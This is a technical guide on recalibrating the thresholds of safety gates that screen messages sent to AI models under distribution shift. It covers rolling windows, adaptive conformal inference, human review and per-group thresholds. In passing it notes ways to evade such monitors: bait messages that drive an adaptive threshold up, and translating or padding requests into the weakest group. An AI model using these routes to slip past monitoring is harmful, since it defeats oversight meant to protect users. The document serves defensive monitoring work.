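An operator whose gate no longer meets its error limits can move the threshold or change the detector. Moving the threshold takes much less work, but it is enough only if some threshold still meets the limits. To check this, the operator should set the limits in advance, such as at most 1% false positives and 30% misses, and try possible thresholds on fresh labelled examples. If none meets both limits, the operator has to retrain or replace the detector.

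With 100 harmful examples, the margin of error on the miss rate is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a gate that would miss 25% after a reset from one that would still miss 63%. If the miss rate falls between those two, an operator might reset the threshold immediately to stop the excess false positives, and retrain the detector while the new threshold is in use.

Retraining the detector also requires resetting the threshold, because a new detector has its own score scale. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six candidate models for a gate that decides when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms varied more than threefold between the models. In the worst case, a model lost 28 points of F1 when it ran at another model's threshold.

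### Resetting on fresh harmless traffic

A reset to a false-positive budget takes six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent inputs, including those that the gate flagged.
2. Remove duplicates and anything in the detector's training data. Have people read the highest-scoring inputs and take out the harmful ones.
3. Set the new threshold on this sample.
4. Test it on a second sample of harmless traffic and on stored harmful examples of each kind.
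5. Run it in a shadow deployment alongside the old threshold.
6. Release it, and keep the old threshold together with the detector and model versions it belongs to. Decide beforehand what result would trigger a return to it.

If each reset used only messages that passed the gate, the gate would become stricter every time. In the bell-curve example, those messages exclude the top 1% of harmless scores. Flagging the top 1% of the rest brings the false-positive rate to 2%, and another such reset brings it to 3%. An automatic filter that removes suspicious-looking messages from the sample has a similar effect.

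Harmful messages left in the sample raise the threshold instead. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful messages. They hardly affect the threshold for a 1% budget, which allows 100 messages above it. A 0.1% budget allows only ten, and about four of those would be harmful. This raises the threshold from 3.09 to 3.24 and the miss rate from 54% to 59%.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows that the source of a sample affects the threshold even after careful cleaning. Its harmless pool consists of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, without toxic conversations, very long messages, duplicates or text from the training data. Thresholds that flagged 1% of this pool flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second pool, cleaned the same way, from the chatbot collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. Resetting the threshold on the second pool increased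 the number of test requests that the guard model WildGuard let through from 177 to 258 of 344. But 28% of the prompts in that pool contained markers left by the removal of personal data, so a threshold set on it may not suit live traffic without such markers.

Before resetting the threshold, an operator can run the old and new thresholds side by side to estimate how many more harmful messages the new one would miss. Suppose the harmless mean has risen by 0.5 and the operator plans to raise the threshold from 2.33 to 2.83. Of a million messages, about 24,000 score between the two thresholds, and about 180 of these are harmful. Reviewers who read a random 2,000 of the 24,000 would find about 15 harmful ones.

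Some gates need thresholds set on whole histories because their past decisions affect later scores. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) describe a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. It compares each prediction of a machine's remaining life with earlier predictions it accepted. When they set the threshold on individual predictions for a 5% false-alarm limit, the monitor flagged 14% of the harmless ones in one dataset. When they instead set the threshold by replaying whole machine histories, the false-alarm rate was 2.7% across all test data. This method needs at least 19 harmless histories for a 5% limit. Operators of gates that track conversations should likewise replay whole conversations.

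### How far back the sample should go

A longer window makes the threshold less noisy because it contains more examples, but it also includes older traffic, which makes the threshold stale. Suppose the mean score of harmless traffic rises by 0.01 a day, and the operator collects 200 harmless examples a day and resets the threshold daily to target a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows the true false-positive rate on the following day.

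| Window | Examples | Average false-positive rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| 7 days | 1,400 | 1.1% | 0.3 points |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 1.5% | 0.2 points |
| 90 days | 18,000 | 2.6% | 0.2 points |

A window of one to two weeks works best here. It should be shorter if drift is faster and longer if the daily sample is smaller. If use differs between weekdays and weekends, the window should cover whole weeks.

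A threshold set on a rolling window adjusts slowly after a sudden change. If the harmless mean jumps by 0.5, false positives rise to 3.4%. Ten days later, the rate is still 2.0% with a 30-day window, because two thirds of the examples predate the jump. An operator who knows when the change happened, as with a product launch, should discard all earlier examples.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of choosing a window, an operator can adjust the threshold after every error. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this. For a gate with a limit α on misses, let αₜ be the share of harmful control scores that lie below the current threshold. After each harmful input,

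αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the gate missed the input and 0 if it caught it, and γ is the step size.

With a limit of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points and a catch raises it by 0.05. If αₜ starts at 10%, the sequence miss, catch, catch, miss moves it to 9.55%, 9.60%, 9.65% and then 9.20%. With 1,000 harmful control examples, this moves the threshold from about the 100th-lowest score to about the 92nd-lowest. Nine catches offset one miss, so αₜ stays level only if the gate misses one in ten harmful inputs.

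The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below zero, the gate flags everything, so it can't miss the next harmful input and αₜ rises again. The same happens in reverse above 100%. So αₜ can move only a limited distance in total, and since that distance equals γT times the gap between α and the average error, the gap must shrink as T grows:

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

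With the numbers above, the right side is 181/T, so the average is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the limit only after 18,100 harmful inputs, or six months at 100 a day. The guarantee covers only the average, so a gate that flagged everything on nine days and passed everything on the tenth would meet a 10% limit.

With a larger step size, the threshold follows changes faster but swings more. Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of stock-market volatility, with ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They plotted four of 12 stocks, chosen because a fixed rule clearly failed on them. The adaptive rule stayed within chance variation of 90% on those four and did well on all 12. Much of their further theory requires a fixed set of reference scores. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) criticises that requirement,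 because under shift the most recent data should set the reference. Its experiments often use a rolling window of recent scores.

### Why unseen misses break the rule

The update requires errₜ for every harmful input, including those that passed. A gate's operator usually learns only about harmful inputs that the gate flagged, and for those errₜ is always 0. Each flagged input confirmed as harmful then raises αₜ by 0.05 percentage points, and nothing lowers it. After 1,800 such inputs, αₜ reaches 100% and the gate passes everything.

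Random audits can find errors among the inputs the gate passed. If reviewers read 1% of those inputs, the operator can count each miss they find as 100 misses. But with a step size of 0.005, a single discovered miss would then lower αₜ by about 50 percentage points. To avoid such jumps, the operator would have to make the step size about 100 times smaller, and the threshold would adapt about 100 times more slowly.

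The rule suits a false-positive budget better. Reviewers of flagged inputs see the false positives, and when harm is rare, the operator can treat everything that passes as harmless with little error. However, attackers could exploit the rule by sending many harmless messages designed to trigger the gate, since each false flag would push the threshold up.

### Methods built for partial feedback

Several methods work with fewer labels. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) covers systems that see the correct answer only if it is among the answers they offered. In document search, for example, a user can point to the right document only if the system retrieved it. The method's guarantee requires independent draws from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang,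 Kim and Park, 2026) extends the approach to arbitrary sequences, even ones that react to the system's earlier choices. But that system still learns that it made an error, even when it doesn't learn the right answer, whereas a gate that passes a harmful message gets no signal.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, drop that signal too. For each input, their method either decides automatically or asks for the label, and it never learns whether an automatic decision was right. It asks at random. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that input, and the method gradually favours the thresholds that did well. Over T inputs it asks for a share T^(−1/3) of the labels. With m candidate thresholds and a chosen level β, its expected coverage is at least

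β − (2√(ln m) + 1) / T^(1/3).

For a million inputs and 32 thresholds, that means 10,000 labels and a shortfall of at most 4.7 points.

They tested the method on safety prompts with a small classifier that sorts each prompt into one safe category or 13 harmful ones. The classifier was 79% accurate on ordinary prompts and 59% accurate on adversarial rewrites. With labels for about 5% of prompts, the method needed only slightly larger sets of plausible categories than adaptive conformal inference did with every label. In one setting on the rewrites, the sets included the correct category 72% of the time and averaged three categories, which would often leave a gate without a clear decision.

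This guarantee is weak for a gate when harmful messages are rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the 10,000 labels include about ten harmful messages, and missing every harmful message would lower coverage by only 0.1 percentage points. The proof also assumes that the sequence of inputs is fixed in advance, which excludes attackers who respond to the gate's decisions.

### Human review that moves the threshold

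Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, limit misses directly. Their gate flags unfamiliar images, and a miss is an unfamiliar image that passes as familiar, which the title calls a "false positive". At first, people review every image. Later, they review every flagged image and a random 20% of those that pass, so each miss in that sample counts five times. The gate lets more images through only when an upper confidence limit on its miss rate is at most 5%.

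How long this takes depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In a simulation, the gate reached its first usable threshold after 1,770 inputs when 20% were unfamiliar and after 14,167 when 2.5% were, which is about 354 unfamiliar inputs in each case. If a safety gate needed the same number of harmful inputs and one in 1,000 was harmful, people would have to review about 354,000 messages before the gate could pass any automatically. After that, reviewing 20% of the messages that pass would take about 200,000 reviews a day if the gate received a million messages daily.

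The guarantee holds only while the unfamiliar inputs keep the same distribution. Vishwakarma and colleagues estimate the miss rate from a window of recent unfamiliar examples and declare a change when the estimate's lower confidence limit exceeds 5%. The gate can then empty the window and send everything to people again, which stops the misses immediately. They preferred a window of 10,000 examples to one of 5,000. The smaller window detected the change sooner, but its estimates were too uncertain for the gate to get close to the best threshold.

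*ASAT* (2025) uses human feedback to update both the threshold and the scores, so it can also fix some ranking failures. It assumes the human labels are correct, and it too would need a restart after a shift.

### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use a gate that releases a language model's answer only if the answer's uncertainty score is low enough. They aim to keep the share of wrong answers among those released below a limit at every moment, instead of on average. An automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong.

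The method runs one betting test, like the drift test described earlier, for each of 15 candidate thresholds. With a 20% error limit and a bet of 0.5, each correct answer multiplies a threshold's wealth by 1.1 and each wrong one by 0.6. To keep the total chance of a false certificate at 10%, the wealth must reach 150. This takes about 145 answers if 10% of them are wrong, but the wealth tends to shrink if 20% are wrong. The gate uses the most permissive threshold that has reached 150, and releases nothing until one does.

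Khosravi and Huo tested ten methods under 16 combinations of dataset, limit and question order, with ten runs of each. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | Broke the limit in at least one run | Released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
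| Release every answer | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The method released nothing in nine of the 16 combinations, although the paper's summary describes it as never refusing everything. Most of these refusals were probably correct, because eight of these combinations used a medical dataset with a limit of 5% or 10%, and no threshold met either limit in a separate test on that dataset. The shifts were also mild in one respect, since they only reordered the same questions, for example by putting the hard ones last.

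The count of broken limits can also leave out times when the error rate exceeded the limit. In a test on a model that kept training during use, Khosravi and Huo ignored the first 500 released answers and allowed a statistical margin above the limit. In one run with a 40% limit, the running error rate reached 57.7%, but they did not count this as a violation.

The method also has to check answers that the gate withholds, or it can't certify a more permissive threshold and stays at its current one. When Khosravi and Huo checked only a random 10% of answers on a set of math problems, the first certificate took 705 answers instead of 70, the share released fell from 93% to 47%, and six of 20 runs broke the limit instead of one.

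The rarity of harmful messages would be a bigger obstacle for a safety gate. Even with the largest bet the method allows, certifying that at most one passed message in 10,000 is harmful would require checking about 100,000 messages and finding none harmful.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

A gate with a cap on either error rate needs no new threshold when only the base rate changes. A threshold based on costs does, and the operator can estimate the new base rate b without new labels:

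flag rate = detection rate × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b).

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive and one message in 1,000 is harmful. In the bell-curve example, the best threshold is then 2.27. At that threshold, the gate catches 77% of harmful messages and flags 1.2% of harmless ones, or 1.25% of all messages. If the overall flag rate rises to 2%, the equation gives a base rate of 1.1%. The best threshold then falls to 1.46, where the gate catches 94% of harmful messages and flags 7% of harmless ones.

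*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) generalises this to any number of classes. The detector can be biased or inaccurate, as long as its table of error rates is invertible. For a gate, the table is invertible whenever the detection rate differs from the false-positive rate.

An older method, by Saerens and colleagues, uses the detector's probabilities instead of its flags. As *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) explains, it adjusts each original probability to the current estimate of the base rate, averages the results to get a new estimate, and repeats. Suppose a detector was calibrated on data that was half harmful, and it gives three messages probabilities of 90%, 20% and 10%. Their average is 40%. Adjusting to that base rate changes the probabilities to 86%, 14% and 7%, which average 36%. With more rounds,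 the estimate settles near 32%.

This works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the method requires a fully calibrated classifier. Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration, since the best-ranking model in *When to Assist and What to Suggest* was also the worst calibrated. The flag-rate equation is therefore safer for most guard models.

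Both methods assume that each class keeps its score distribution. Suppose the base rate is still one in 1,000, but the flag rate has reached 2% because the mean harmless score rose by 0.2. The equation again gives a base rate of 1.1%, so the operator lowers the threshold to 1.46 when it should go up. The false positive rate then reaches 10%.

Repeating the estimate at another threshold can expose this mistake. If only the base rate has changed, both thresholds give the same estimate. Here, a threshold of 3 gives 0.3% instead of 1.1%, so something else must have changed.

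### Separate thresholds for languages, products and lengths

When scores differ between groups of inputs, a single threshold can be too strict for one group and too loose for another. In the earlier example, documents score 2 points lower than ordinary prompts, whether harmless or harmful. If documents and prompts each make up half of the traffic, a single threshold with 1% false positives overall misses 17% of harmful prompts and 85% of harmful documents, or 51% on average. Separate thresholds of 2.33 for prompts and 0.33 for documents give the same false-positive rate and miss 25% of each. Separate thresholds can therefore fix what looks like a ranking failure in the pooled scores.

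Each group needs its own control set. Showing with 95% confidence that a group is within a 1% false-positive budget takes at least 299 independent harmless examples. Twelve languages, three products and two length ranges make 72 groups, or about 21,500 examples. Three or four of those groups could still exceed the budget by chance. To be 95% confident that all 72 are within it, the operator needs 724 examples per group, or about 52,000 in total. If one message in 1,000 is in Swahili, collecting 299 Swahili examples takes about 299,000 messages.

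For a small group, the operator can assume the scores have the same distribution shape as the rest of the traffic and estimate only the group's mean and standard deviation. With 50 examples and scores that follow a bell curve, a 1% target typically gives a true rate between 0.5% and 2%. If the group has more extreme scores than a bell curve predicts, the rate will be higher.

Another way to form groups is to cluster the detector's own activations, as Chen and colleagues did. Their rescaling needs no retraining because it uses only the scores and cluster assignments that the detector has already computed. The calibration data included the 1% samples mentioned earlier and half of the familiar harmless examples.

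Attackers can choose which group their requests fall into. If the gate is weakest in one language or on long inputs, they can translate or pad their requests, so the operator has to check detection in every group.

### Matching the remedy to the shift

| Shift | Remedy | Labels needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic changes suddenly | Reset on traffic from after the change | A harmless sample, with people checking the highest scores | Detection falls if harmless and harmful scores have moved closer together |
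| Harmless traffic drifts slowly | Rolling window, or adaptive updates on false positives | Regular harmless samples, or reviews of flagged inputs | A long window is stale and a short one noisy; attackers can push the threshold up with harmless bait |
| All scores in one language, product or length range move together | Separate threshold for that group | At least 299 harmless examples per group for a 1% budget, plus harmful ones to check detection | Small groups lack examples; attackers switch to the weakest group |
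| New harm scores like harmless traffic | Retrain or replace the detector, then set a new threshold | Examples of the new harm and a separate control set | Detection of older attacks can fall |
| Monitored model changes | Score the stored control prompts again and reset | None, if the stored labels are still valid | The stored prompts no longer resemble the traffic |
| Only the base rate changes | Keep a threshold that caps an error rate; recalculate one based on costs | None, if both error rates are known | The estimate is wrong if either class's scores have also moved |
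| Harmful inputs keep changing | Review flagged inputs and a random share of passed ones, and update the threshold | Continuous human labels | Rare harm gives too few misses to learn from |
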